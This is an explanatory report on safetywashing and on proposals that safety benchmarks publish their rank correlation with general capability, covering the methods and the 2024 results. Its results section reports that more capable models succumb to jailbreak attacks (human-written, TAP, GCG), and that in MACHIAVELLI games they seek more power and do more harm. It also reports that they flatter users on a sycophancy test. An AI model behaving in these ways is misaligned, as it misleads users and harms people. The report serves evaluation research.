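# Should new AI benchmarks report their correlation with general capability?

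## What is a capability correlation, and who asked for it to be published?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Capability benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or performance at a task such as solving mathematics problems. Developers of safety benchmarks present them as measures of a safety property, such as honesty, fairness or resistance to misuse. Models that score higher on capability benchmarks often score higher on safety benchmarks too, and a capability correlation measures how closely the two scores are related. In 2024 a group led by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, asked developers of new safety benchmarks to publish this correlation.

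TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common false beliefs, shows why they wanted the number. Suppose a company releases a chat model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), then a version with 70 billion. The larger model scores higher, and the company announces that it is more truthful and therefore safer. That may be right, perhaps because the company trained the new model to avoid saying things it has reason to reject. But a larger model usually also knows more facts, so it will get more factual questions right whatever its tendency to mislead. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell these explanations apart.

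Capability can increase a lot with model size. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined results on twelve capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, with zero as the average of the chat models tested. Meta's Llama-2 chat model scored −1.86 with 7 billion parameters, −0.78 with 13 billion and 1.21 with 70 billion. Readers cannot simply correct for size, because the 8-billion-parameter model of the next generation, Llama-3, scored 1.10, almost as high as the Llama-2 model nearly nine times its size. To know whether a safety score reflects more than capability, they need a measure of capability itself.

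### The basic terms

In this report, general capability means whatever makes some models score higher than others across most capability benchmarks. The idea rests on the statistical observation that a model that does well on science questions also tends to do well on mathematics and reading. It does not require the model to have a single faculty of intelligence.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The capability correlation is a rank correlation, so only the order of the models counts. It is 1 if ranking the models from most to least capable also ranks them from most to least safe by the benchmark's scoring, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. A value near 0 means that a model's capability rank gives little help in guessing its safety rank. Ren and colleagues write these values as percentages, so 80% means 0.8.

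The other two terms explain the correlation's purpose. Safetywashing means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Differential safety progress means an improvement in safety beyond what more capability brings. Ren and colleagues illustrate the difference with ordinary computing, where engineers can usually tell a faster system from a more secure one. If speed and security were as closely linked as capability and safety are in AI, someone could pass off work on speed as security research.

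Safetywashing need not involve bad faith. The same paper describes three ways it comes about. Companies want to look responsible, especially when the public or a regulator is watching. Researchers who apply for grants have a reason to describe capability work in terms of safety. And work by a well-known safety team tends to be labeled "safety" by default, even when it would pass as ordinary capability research if other people had written it. Outsiders could check the label against a published correlation, though this would not settle anyone's motives.

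A more capable system is less likely to cause an accident through incompetence, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm. A rise in a capability-linked safety score can therefore reflect a real improvement in one property while the overall risk stays the same or grows. This is why Ren and colleagues do not accept the argument that capability gains make models safer anyway.

### The text of the proposal

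Ren and colleagues end their paper with three recommendations. First, new safety evaluations "should empirically report their capabilities correlation." Second, benchmark makers should look for safety properties that do not rise and fall with capability, because a benchmark built on such a property rewards differential progress. Third, model developers should not claim improved safety unless they have made differential progress, and should not support such claims with safety benchmarks that are highly correlated with capability. Developers should also keep reassessing the benchmarks they rely on, since new training techniques can change how a benchmark relates to capability.

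The reporting rule requires only disclosure, so a benchmark with a correlation of 90% satisfies it as long as its makers publish the figure. The rule doesn't specify which models or capability benchmarks to use, or what value counts as failure, although Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low when discussing their own results. The design advice goes further and calls for people to build different tests, but Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A test that returned random numbers, for example, would have a correlation near zero.

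The rule for developers covers companies that the reporting rule doesn't. The company that quotes a score on a benchmark usually didn't make the benchmark, and it can leave the correlation out of its announcement even if the original paper reports it.

Ren and colleagues distinguish two uses of benchmarks. A benchmark gives researchers a score to compete on, and it supplies diagnostic information about what models can do, which can guide policy. The proposal concerns the first use. If a whole field works to raise a score, it matters a great deal whether training a bigger model would have raised it anyway. A test of whether a model has reached some dangerous level of skill, however, is supposed to track capability, so a high correlation is no objection to it.

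The correlation is also meant to help researchers choose what to work on. If a safety property reliably improves as models become more capable, a researcher who expects capability to keep growing may do better to work on something else. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to concentrate on the problems that would persist, and they see the correlation as a way to find them.

### Why measure instead of arguing?

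The case for measuring capability correlations is that researchers' opinions were a poor guide to which safety problems were distinct from capability. Ren and colleagues set out competing arguments for six fields of safety research, then calculated correlations for the benchmarks in each field.

Adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail, is the clearest example. Its correlation with general capability depended on the benchmark and could not be inferred from the name of the field. An older benchmark of deliberately difficult language questions had a capability correlation of 81.5%, while a test with automatically generated jailbreaks (prompts built to get a model past its refusals) had one of −42.8%. General arguments about robustness do not predict this difference. One can argue that robustness has little to do with general capability, since a person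 who tolerates poison better than others is not more intelligent as a result. One can argue just as easily that the two are closely related, since a model that copes with hard and unusual inputs generalises better, and generalising well is much of what people mean by intelligence.

This is good evidence that such arguments can fail, but weaker evidence of how often they do. Ren and colleagues did not ask researchers to write down predictions before seeing the results. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, wrote the arguments on both sides, and many of them concern whether a field deserves attention rather than what its benchmarks correlate with. Intuition also did well in one case. On tests of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security, a model scores as safer the less it knows. Ren and colleagues skipped the debate for these tests because they considered it obvious that the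 correlation would be negative, and it was strongly negative. So the reason given for the proposal holds best where informed people could plausibly disagree about the correlation. That includes honesty, ethics and robustness, which make up much of what safety benchmarks are meant to measure.

### Where the idea comes from

The concern is older than the 2024 paper. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analysing how AI research affects the risk of catastrophe, has a section on the balance between safety and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika both later worked on the 2024 paper, and Hendrycks contributed the idea for it.

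Hendrycks and Mazeika compare three models. Model B scores higher than the starting model, A, on a safety metric but no higher on general capability. Model C scores higher than A on both. B is the clearer improvement, because greater capability can help or harm safety, which makes the net effect of C uncertain. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the unintended capability gain in C a "capabilities externality". They advised researchers who propose a safety method to measure how much it improves the safety metric and how much it changes ordinary indicators of capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Both their paper and the 2024 study cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks for the idea of differential progress.

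Hendrycks and Mazeika had also anticipated the TruthfulQA problem. They wrote that truthfulness can consist of accuracy, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty. Raising accuracy advances general capability, so they recommended that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty.

The 2022 advice was for the inventor of a method to do the measuring, by comparing a model before and after applying it, while the 2024 recommendation is for the maker of a benchmark, who has to look across many models. The check then happens earlier, before anyone has used the benchmark to claim progress. The result is also less specific, because a correlation across dozens of models describes the benchmark in general and cannot show why a particular model's score rose.

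Psychologists had met a similar problem long before. Kelley (1927) discussed tests of "intelligence" and tests of "achievement". Teachers treated the two as different things, and some divided a child's score on one by the score on the other to find out whether the child was performing up to his or her ability. Kelley estimated that at least 90 per cent of what the two kinds of test measured was the same. He used the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two words refer to different things because they sound different, when they refer to the same thing. Ren and colleagues borrow the term to suggest that some safety research may be capability research under another name.

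Kelley did not deny that intelligence and achievement differ, but he held that any judgement about the difference had to rest on the small part that the two kinds of test did not share. He thought that, with the tests of his day, this part was too small to sort a whole class of pupils by, but that good tests could sometimes show when a child's intelligence and achievement really were far apart. Similarly, a benchmark that correlates highly with capability is a poor tool for separating safety from capability across models in general, but an individual model may still depart from the pattern.

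Kelley paired the jangle fallacy with the "jingle" fallacy, a name he credited to an earlier writer. It is the mistake of treating different things as the same because they share a name. Adversarial robustness looks like an example, since the two benchmarks above both carry that label but their correlations with capability have opposite signs.

Campbell and Fiske formalized the test three decades later in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They argued that a new measure of a psychological construct, meaning a property such as anxiety or intelligence that nobody can observe directly, needs two kinds of support. It should agree with other, independent ways of measuring the same construct (convergent validity), and it should differ from measures of other constructs (discriminant validity). A test can therefore fail because it correlates too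 highly with tests it was meant to differ from.

Campbell and Fiske's classic example was a test of "social intelligence". In data that Robert Thorndike published in 1936, three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the subtest of the same type from a test of general mental alertness. The social subtests had no more in common with each other than with an ordinary intelligence test, so Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data did not establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

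A capability correlation is a check of discriminant validity in this sense, with general capability as the familiar construct. It covers only part of what Campbell and Fiske asked for. They wanted several constructs, each measured by several methods, because two tests can correlate simply by sharing a format. If a safety benchmark and most of the capability benchmarks are all multiple-choice, some of their agreement may come from skill at multiple-choice questions. A capability correlation also provides no convergent evidence. To show that a benchmark measures honesty, its makers would have to show that it agrees with some other good measure of honesty.

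### Safety benchmarks only, or anything new?

As written, the recommendation on reporting covers only safety evaluations. A broader proposal would cover any benchmark whose makers say it measures something new.

The abstract that Ren and colleagues published in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, comes close to stating the broader version, which concerns benchmarks in general. It begins by saying that scores on popular benchmarks closely follow model scale, which suggests that most of them measure much the same thing, yet researchers keep designing new ones, "many of which claim to measure novel phenomena". It ends by returning to safety research, which it says should favour metrics that do not correlate highly with scale.

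The reasoning from psychology supports the broad proposal at least as well as the narrow one. Campbell and Fiske required discriminant evidence for any measure of a new trait, on the principle that "One cannot define without implying distinctions". If the makers of a social reasoning or creativity benchmark present it as more than another test of general ability, they imply such a distinction, just as the makers of an honesty benchmark do, but makers who offer a new mathematics benchmark simply as a harder one do not.

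When a new capability benchmark turns out to measure general capability, researchers have spent effort on a redundant test. The same flaw in a safety benchmark is more serious, because a company may tell its customers or a regulator that a model has become safer when it has only become more capable. The narrow proposal addresses this more serious error, but someone has to decide which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks, and the answer is not always obvious. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, looks like a plain test of scientific knowledge. Ren and colleagues included it among the safety benchmarks they examined because its makers also offered it for experiments in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that surpass them. The narrow proposal would therefore require a capability correlation for GPQA but not for an equally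 difficult science test without that stated purpose.

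## How is it calculated, and against which measure of capability?

Benchmark makers calculate the correlation by comparing the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on safety. The arithmetic is simple, so most of the judgement goes into deciding how to score capability.

### From twelve benchmarks to one score

The calculation starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues chose twelve benchmarks. HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and COPA test everyday common sense. MMLU is an exam in academic subjects, MedQA in medicine, and ARC Challenge in school science. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and LogiQA and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) mostly test reasoning. In LAMBADA, a model must guess the last word of a passage. None of the twelve requires a model to write software or use tools.

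Ren and colleagues made one table for 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and another for 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text. The models came from families such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Falcon and had between 0.5 billion and 180 billion parameters.

Raw percentages are hard to combine, because a gap of ten points may be small on one benchmark and large on another. Ren and colleagues therefore standardise each column:

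standardised score = (model's score − average score on that benchmark) ÷ standard deviation on that benchmark

The standard deviation measures how widely the models' scores spread around the average. If the average on a benchmark is 60% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a model that scores 75% gets a standardised score of 1.5. After this step every column has an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1.

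The next step is principal component analysis, a common way of replacing many related measurements with a few. With only two benchmarks, one could draw it. Each model would be a point on a graph, and if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the other, the points form a long, slanting cloud. The first principal component is the line through the cloud along which the points are most spread out, and a model's position along that line is its score. With twelve benchmarks the graph has twelve dimensions, but the idea is the same. As a formula:

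capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ to z₁₂ are the model's standardised scores, and w₁ to w₁₂ are the benchmarks' weights, which are the same for every model. The analysis finds the weights that make the capability scores vary as much as possible across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variation. Benchmarks that are more closely related to the others get larger weights. Reversing the sign of every weight would give the same variation, so the analyst chooses the signs that make a higher score mean a more capable model.

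Among the chat models, scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. A score is meaningful only relative to those of other models in the same analysis. Base and chat models were analyzed separately, so Llama-2 70B's scores of 2.10 as a base model and 1.21 as a chat model don't show that chat training made it less capable.

Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so a table with twelve benchmarks contains 12 units of variance. The first component captured 70.8% of this variance for chat models (about 8.5 units) and 78.3% for base models. If the benchmarks were unrelated and there were many models, it would capture only about one unit. A single capability score therefore preserves most of the differences between these models, but it is a weaker guide to difficult mathematics than to common sense or exam knowledge. Among chat models, the rank correlation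 between a benchmark and the capability score ranged from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA.

According to their appendix, Ren and colleagues used rank correlations between the benchmarks as a step in the component analysis. The usual method uses ordinary correlations between the scores, which can produce somewhat different weights.

### From capability scores to a correlation

The capability score does not include results from the safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues run the same models on the safety benchmark and, where necessary, reverse the scoring so that a higher number means a safer model. For example, developers of robustness benchmarks often report the share of attacks that succeed, so Ren and colleagues use the share that fail.

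They then calculate Spearman's rank correlation. When no two models tie, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. Suppose there are six models, with rank 1 for the most capable, and two invented safety benchmarks, P and Q, on which rank 1 is the safest.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E | Model F |
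|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Safety rank on P | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Safety rank on Q | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

On benchmark P, four models are one place away from their capability rank and two match it exactly. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. On benchmark Q, the differences are 3, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3 places. Their squares add up to 32, so the correlation is 1 − 192/210, or 0.09. Capability rank alone therefore predicts the models' order on P almost perfectly, but does little better than chance on Q. If a lower score on P meant a safer model and nobody had reversed the scores before ranking, the same results would have given −0.89.

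The calculation uses only ranks, so it isn't distorted when scores level off near the top or bottom of a benchmark, but it also ignores the size of the gaps between models. In the 2024 study, the two most capable chat models were 0.27 apart in capability and the two least capable were 3.02 apart, yet each pair differs by one rank. It ignores gaps in safety scores too, so a benchmark on which scores rose only from 90% to 91% across the whole range of models, always in order of capability, would have a correlation of 1. Ren and colleagues consider a benchmark suitable for safetywashing when the correlation is high and scores also rise steeply with capability, but the figure they ask benchmark makers to report is only the correlation.

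As a check, Ren and colleagues also calculate a compute correlation, in which the amount of computation spent on training a model takes the place of its capability score. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Where they had no published estimate they used a rule of thumb:

training FLOPs = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Ren and colleagues could get this figure for 21 of the 26 chat models. For image-recognition models, they used accuracy on ImageNet as the measure of capability.

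### Is there one general capability to correlate with?

The evidence for a general capability is that models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated. The existence of a first principal component is not evidence of one, because any table of scores has a first principal component, even a table of random numbers. Among the chat models in the 2024 study, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5%. Other researchers have found the same pattern in larger collections of models, but they disagree about how to explain it.

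Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied the methods of human intelligence testing. They began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Every pair of the twelve tests correlated positively, with a mean of 0.73 and a range from 0.35 to 0.99. A general factor (an unobserved quantity that statisticians introduce to explain why scores rise and fall together) accounted for 66% of the variance. Human cognitive tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and their general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

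The choice of tests probably explains some of this strength. Ilić and Gignac assembled nine of the twelve from sections of MMLU, and three of those, all tests of factual knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. They accept that this narrow selection may have inflated the general factor. They expected to find four distinct groups of abilities beneath it, but that model failed, so they settled on a general factor plus one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They leave open whether the AI models' general ability is closer to intelligence or to achievement, which Kelley had found hard to tell apart in schoolchildren.

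Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argued that a general factor extracted from benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. He ran a conventional factor analysis on the scores of 4,395 models on 19 BBH tasks and found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the tasks had in common. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between factor score and number of parameters. When he subtracted from each task score what a model of that size would be expected to achieve, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

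Kearns proposed an alternative, the structured capabilities model, in which model size influences several separate capabilities, these capabilities determine the benchmark scores, and each benchmark has its own measurement error. Instead of one dominant factor, it yields two large factors with 41% and 36% of the shared variance and a third with 14%. The model also corrects for the S-shaped relation between ability and test scores, and this correction seems to have broken up the dominant factor. When Kearns left size out and kept only the correction, the split was nearly the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the information about size added little. Kearns himself credits the model with removing a factor that stood in for size. The structured model also predicted scores on an unseen task better than principal components did for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically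 significant.

The link with size is less of a problem for a capability correlation than it sounds, because extra parameters help make models more capable, and a good measure of capability should rise with them. The average correlation of 0.48 that remained after Kearns adjusted for size also suggests that some models are generally more capable than others with the same number of parameters, perhaps because their developers trained them for longer or on better data.

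Both of these collections consist largely of models that anyone can download. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined frontier models, the most capable of their time, using a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The snapshot covers 421 configurations, each a model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering, and 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Among these 96, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component captured 79.4% of the variance. The leading factor rose with release date, which accounted for about half of its variation.

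Zhu mainly asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step use of tools, measure anything distinct. Zhu adjusted every score for release date and used a rule fixed in advance to decide how many factors to keep. Only one factor met the rule, so the economic benchmarks did not form their own. Zhu then predicted the scores on each economic benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%, but this small advantage reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees. Three factors also improved predictions for most of the non-economic benchmarks. These results are evidence of some structure that a single number does not capture, but not of a separate economic capability.

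The percentages from these studies are not directly comparable, because some are shares of all the variance and others are shares of only the variance that the benchmarks have in common. They also depend on the method. When Zhu switched to rank correlations, the leading factor's share rose from 74.5% to 94.5%. Correlations between capability benchmarks are consistently positive and usually large, and this finding is more reliable than the percentages.

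A capability correlation requires a description of how benchmark scores vary together, but not an explanation of why they do. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that psychologists still debate whether the general factor in human testing is real, although most accept it as a coherent description of how abilities vary together. If one number summarises most of the differences between models on ordinary benchmarks, it is reasonable to ask how much a new benchmark adds to it.

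### Choosing the measure of capability

Since Ren and colleagues do not prescribe a reference measure, a benchmark maker could choose among at least five.

| Measure | A model's number | What the calculation requires |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | Weighted sum of its standardised scores | A score for every model on every benchmark |
| Plain average | Mean of its standardised scores | A score for every model on every benchmark |
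| Training compute | Operations used in training | Parameter and token counts, or a published estimate |
| MMLU and GPQA composite | Average of two exam scores | Two scores per model |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Position on a scale fitted to many benchmarks | Scores on a few benchmarks that other models have also taken |

The first principal component and the plain average will usually rank models similarly. A benchmark's weight in the component is proportional to its correlation with the component. Going by the 2024 figures for chat models, MATH would count about two-thirds as much as MedQA, with the other ten benchmarks in between. Weights this similar will mostly affect the ranking of models whose scores are already close. The average is easier to explain and check. The component gives less weight to a benchmark with erratic results, but it cannot correct for a lopsided selection of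 benchmarks. Four of the twelve benchmarks in the 2024 study test common sense, and they pull the component toward it.

Kearns and Zhu both prefer factor analysis to principal components because it sets aside variation specific to one benchmark, such as the effect of an unusual answer format. This is a real advantage, but a benchmark maker who extracts several factors and uses the first as a capability score could get a misleading correlation. In Zhu's prediction test, the first of three factors explained 11% of the variance when used alone, compared with 77% for the plain average, because general ability was spread over all three related factors.

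Training compute has an advantage over any measure made from test results because it involves no questions, so it avoids the problem of shared formats that Campbell and Fiske raised. In the 2024 study, benchmarks' correlations with compute were also similar to their correlations with capability. For two benchmarks of how much users like a model's responses, the two correlations were within about one point of each other.

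Compute is less useful for comparing models from different years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year, although estimates for different model families ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold. An older model can therefore be less capable than a newer one that used less compute. Training compute also leaves out the computation that reasoning models use while they answer. Benchmark makers may not be able to estimate training compute either, because developers of frontier models mostly keep parameter counts secret. Zhu instead used release date, which is public but cannot distinguish a large model from a small one released on the same day.

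An average of MMLU and GPQA would be the cheapest to run. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, MMLU had an 83.2% correlation with the capability score and GPQA 77.7%, so the two together would probably have ranked those models much as all twelve benchmarks did. However, both are multiple-choice, as are many safety benchmarks. The average would also be unsuitable for judging GPQA itself, which Ren and colleagues counted as a safety benchmark, because GPQA would make up half of the capability score.

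The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with gaps in the data. Researchers seldom run new models on old benchmarks or old models on new ones, so a complete table covering several years does not exist. Ho and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, place models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

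expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit those scores. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models' scores link the tests they did take. Epoch AI keeps the index up to date on a different numerical scale, which does not affect a rank correlation.

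Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task can be, measured by the time a human needs to do it, before the model's success rate drops below a set level. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, explained 75% by itself, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. This favours a broad index over one or two exams. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

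The index also has weaknesses. Many of its scores come from outside sources that tested models under different conditions, and its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence. Like the other measures, the index doesn't capture specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A safety benchmark of programming tasks might therefore correlate less with the index simply because some models specialise in programming.

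The index is the most practical of the five measures for a panel that mixes models from several years, because it works even when some scores are missing. Benchmark makers who can run every model themselves would do at least as well with a plain average or a principal component, because they control the testing conditions and readers can recalculate the score from the published table.

### What a calculation in 2026 needs

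Probably none of the twelve benchmarks from the 2024 study still separates frontier models well. The newest, BBH, dates from October 2022. WinoGrande illustrates the problem. Ho and colleagues gave it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so their formula predicts a score of about 83% for GPT-4, which has an estimated capability of 1.60. For OpenAI's later models o3 and GPT-5, at 2.51 and 2.65, it predicts 92.5% and 93.4%. WinoGrande scores can still distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-5, but the roughly one-point gap between o3 and GPT-5 is about as large as the chance error on a test of fewer than 1,300 questions. Models have improved further since GPT-5.

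MATH was the most likely exception. It was the only one of the twelve benchmarks that Epoch AI still ran itself for the 2025 analysis, and it ran only the hardest level. By 2026, even those problems are unlikely to distinguish the leading models. Zhu cites a survey of sixty benchmarks in which nearly half were saturated, meaning that top models' scores had bunched together near the limit. Older benchmarks were more often saturated. The twelve are still adequate for a panel of small, openly available models like those of 2024.

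A calculation for frontier models needs benchmarks on which those models still get clearly different scores. Zhu's selection, for example, includes GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions), GDPval (professional work), Terminal-Bench (tasks at a computer's command line) and τ²-Bench (conversations that require tool use). The strong first component in Zhu's data shows that a modern selection can still yield a single capability score. These benchmarks also vary in format, so skill at multiple-choice questions affects the score less.

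The scores should come from one organisation that tests every model the same way. Benchmark makers also have to decide whether one model at three reasoning settings counts once or three times. In Zhu's data, keeping one setting per model raised the leading factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 90.2%.

The capability score must also exclude the benchmark under examination and any close relative of it. This is easy to overlook with a ready-made index. The 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used include GPQA Diamond and Cybench, a test of hacking skill that its makers present as a way to assess cybersecurity risk. A correlation between Cybench and an index that contains Cybench would be too high, even if only slightly.

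Readers can interpret the correlation only if a benchmark's developers name the capability benchmarks and models they used and publish the table of scores. A correlation of 60% means something different when capability is measured by a common-sense battery from 2024 than by a set of professional tasks from 2026, because the two test different skills. With the table, anyone can substitute another measure of capability and see whether the correlation changes.

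## What did the 2024 study find across safety benchmarks?

Ren and colleagues found that more capable models scored higher on about half of the safety benchmarks they tested. On the others, scores changed little or fell as capability rose, and more capable models did far worse on tests of hazardous knowledge. The table shows the main results for language models. Ren and colleagues normally quote the chat model figures, and the base model figures come from their appendix. A higher score always means a safer model.

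| Area | Benchmark | What a model has to do to score well | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with preferences | MT-Bench | Give good answers to 80 questions with follow-ups | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| | Chatbot Arena | Win users' votes against another model | 62.1% | – |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS | Recognise what is morally acceptable in everyday situations | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| | MACHIAVELLI | Play text adventure games without doing harm | −49.9% | −48.3% |
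| | Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Choose the true answer over a common false belief | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| | QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | Show no preference for the more stereotyped of two sentences | 28.5% | −31.6% |
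| | Discrim-Eval | Make the same decision whatever a person's age, gender or race | 33.2% | 14.1% |
| | BBQ, ambiguous half | Avoid stereotyped guesses when the text does not give the answer | −37.3% | 30.8% |
| Static adversarial text | ANLI | Judge whether one statement follows from another, on examples that fooled older models | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| Jailbreaks | Human jailbreaks | Refuse harmful requests inside prompts that people wrote to get past refusals | −31.4% | −79.2% |
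| | TAP | Refuse them when another language model has written the prompt | −42.8% | −78.7% |
| | GCG | Refuse them when followed by a string of text that an algorithm found | −28.4% | −61.5% |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biology | Fail to answer questions useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −92.5% |
| | WMDP, chemistry | Fail to answer the same kind of question about chemical weapons | −81.1% | −90.8% |
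| | WMDP, computer security | Fail to answer the same kind of question about cyberattacks | −86.0% | −88.4% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and that their capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. The second comparison is a little unfair to the safety benchmarks, because a capability score built from twelve tests contains less chance error than any single test, so other scores tend to correlate with it more strongly. A fairer comparison is with the capability benchmarks' own correlations with the capability score, which ran from 61.5% to 89.7%. MT-Bench, ETHICS, TruthfulQA, GPQA, QuALITY and ANLI all fall well inside that range, so by this measure they look like capability benchmarks.

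Benchmarks that correlated strongly with general capability also correlated strongly with training compute, at 81.6% for ETHICS and 91.6% for QuALITY, for example. Those with low capability correlations tended to have even lower correlations with compute, at 2.8% for CrowS-Pairs and between −9.2% and −22.5% for the jailbreak tests.

These results cover only open models from 2023 and the first half of 2024. Ren and colleagues left out closed models, mainly because many of the tests need the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, which is hard to get from a closed model. They did calculate a capability score for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored clearly higher than every open model in the study, so even in 2024 the correlations did not cover the most capable models.

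The high correlations for alignment are the easiest to explain, because both benchmarks in that area measure how much people like a model's answers, and people prefer competent answers. Chatbot Arena collects users' votes, while MT-Bench has a language model judge the answers by criteria meant to match people's preferences. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, despite having no training in conversation.

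The result for scalable oversight is more open to dispute. Researchers test supervision methods on GPQA and QuALITY, which are ordinary question-answering benchmarks. A researcher could object that these experiments measure how much a method helps when the model is held fixed, so the correlation between raw scores and capability is irrelevant. Ren and colleagues reply that many of these methods are ways of getting more questions right, and that the benchmarks do not separate this from any distinct safety property. The correlations show that a higher raw score on GPQA is not evidence of better oversight, but they can't settle whether a particular method is really capability research.

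### Moral knowledge and moral behaviour

More capable chat models did better on ETHICS but worse on MACHIAVELLI, though both are benchmarks of machine ethics. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise right and wrong in a described situation. In MACHIAVELLI, the model makes choices in a story, and the benchmark measures how much power it seeks, how much harm it does and how often it breaks ethical rules. More capable models did worse on all three measures, with correlations between −46% and −53%. They were also more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer on the sycophancy test.

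Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures what a model knows, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. A more capable model knows more about morality, as it does about most subjects, but may still choose the harmful option when a game rewards that choice.

They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability, and their appendix gives several reasons. Even within ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, the correlation ranged from 38.8% for questions on duties to 75.0% for those on utilitarianism. MACHIAVELLI's score for breaking ethical rules had a correlation of 8.3% among base models and −53% among chat models. MACHIAVELLI scores also differed little between models, so chance can easily change their ranking. The sycophancy result is more reliable because it was almost the same for base and chat models.

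### Adversarial text and jailbreaks

In adversarial robustness, the study found different results for older text benchmarks and jailbreaks. ANLI consists of examples that people wrote to be ones the best language models of the time, such as BERT, got wrong. Those models are now very old, and by 2024 a model's ANLI score mostly reflected its general capability. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to questions from GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. Its correlation with capability was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the original questions, so the attacks did not separate robustness from capability. AdvGLUE++, a version with stronger attacks, had a lower correlation of 45.8%.

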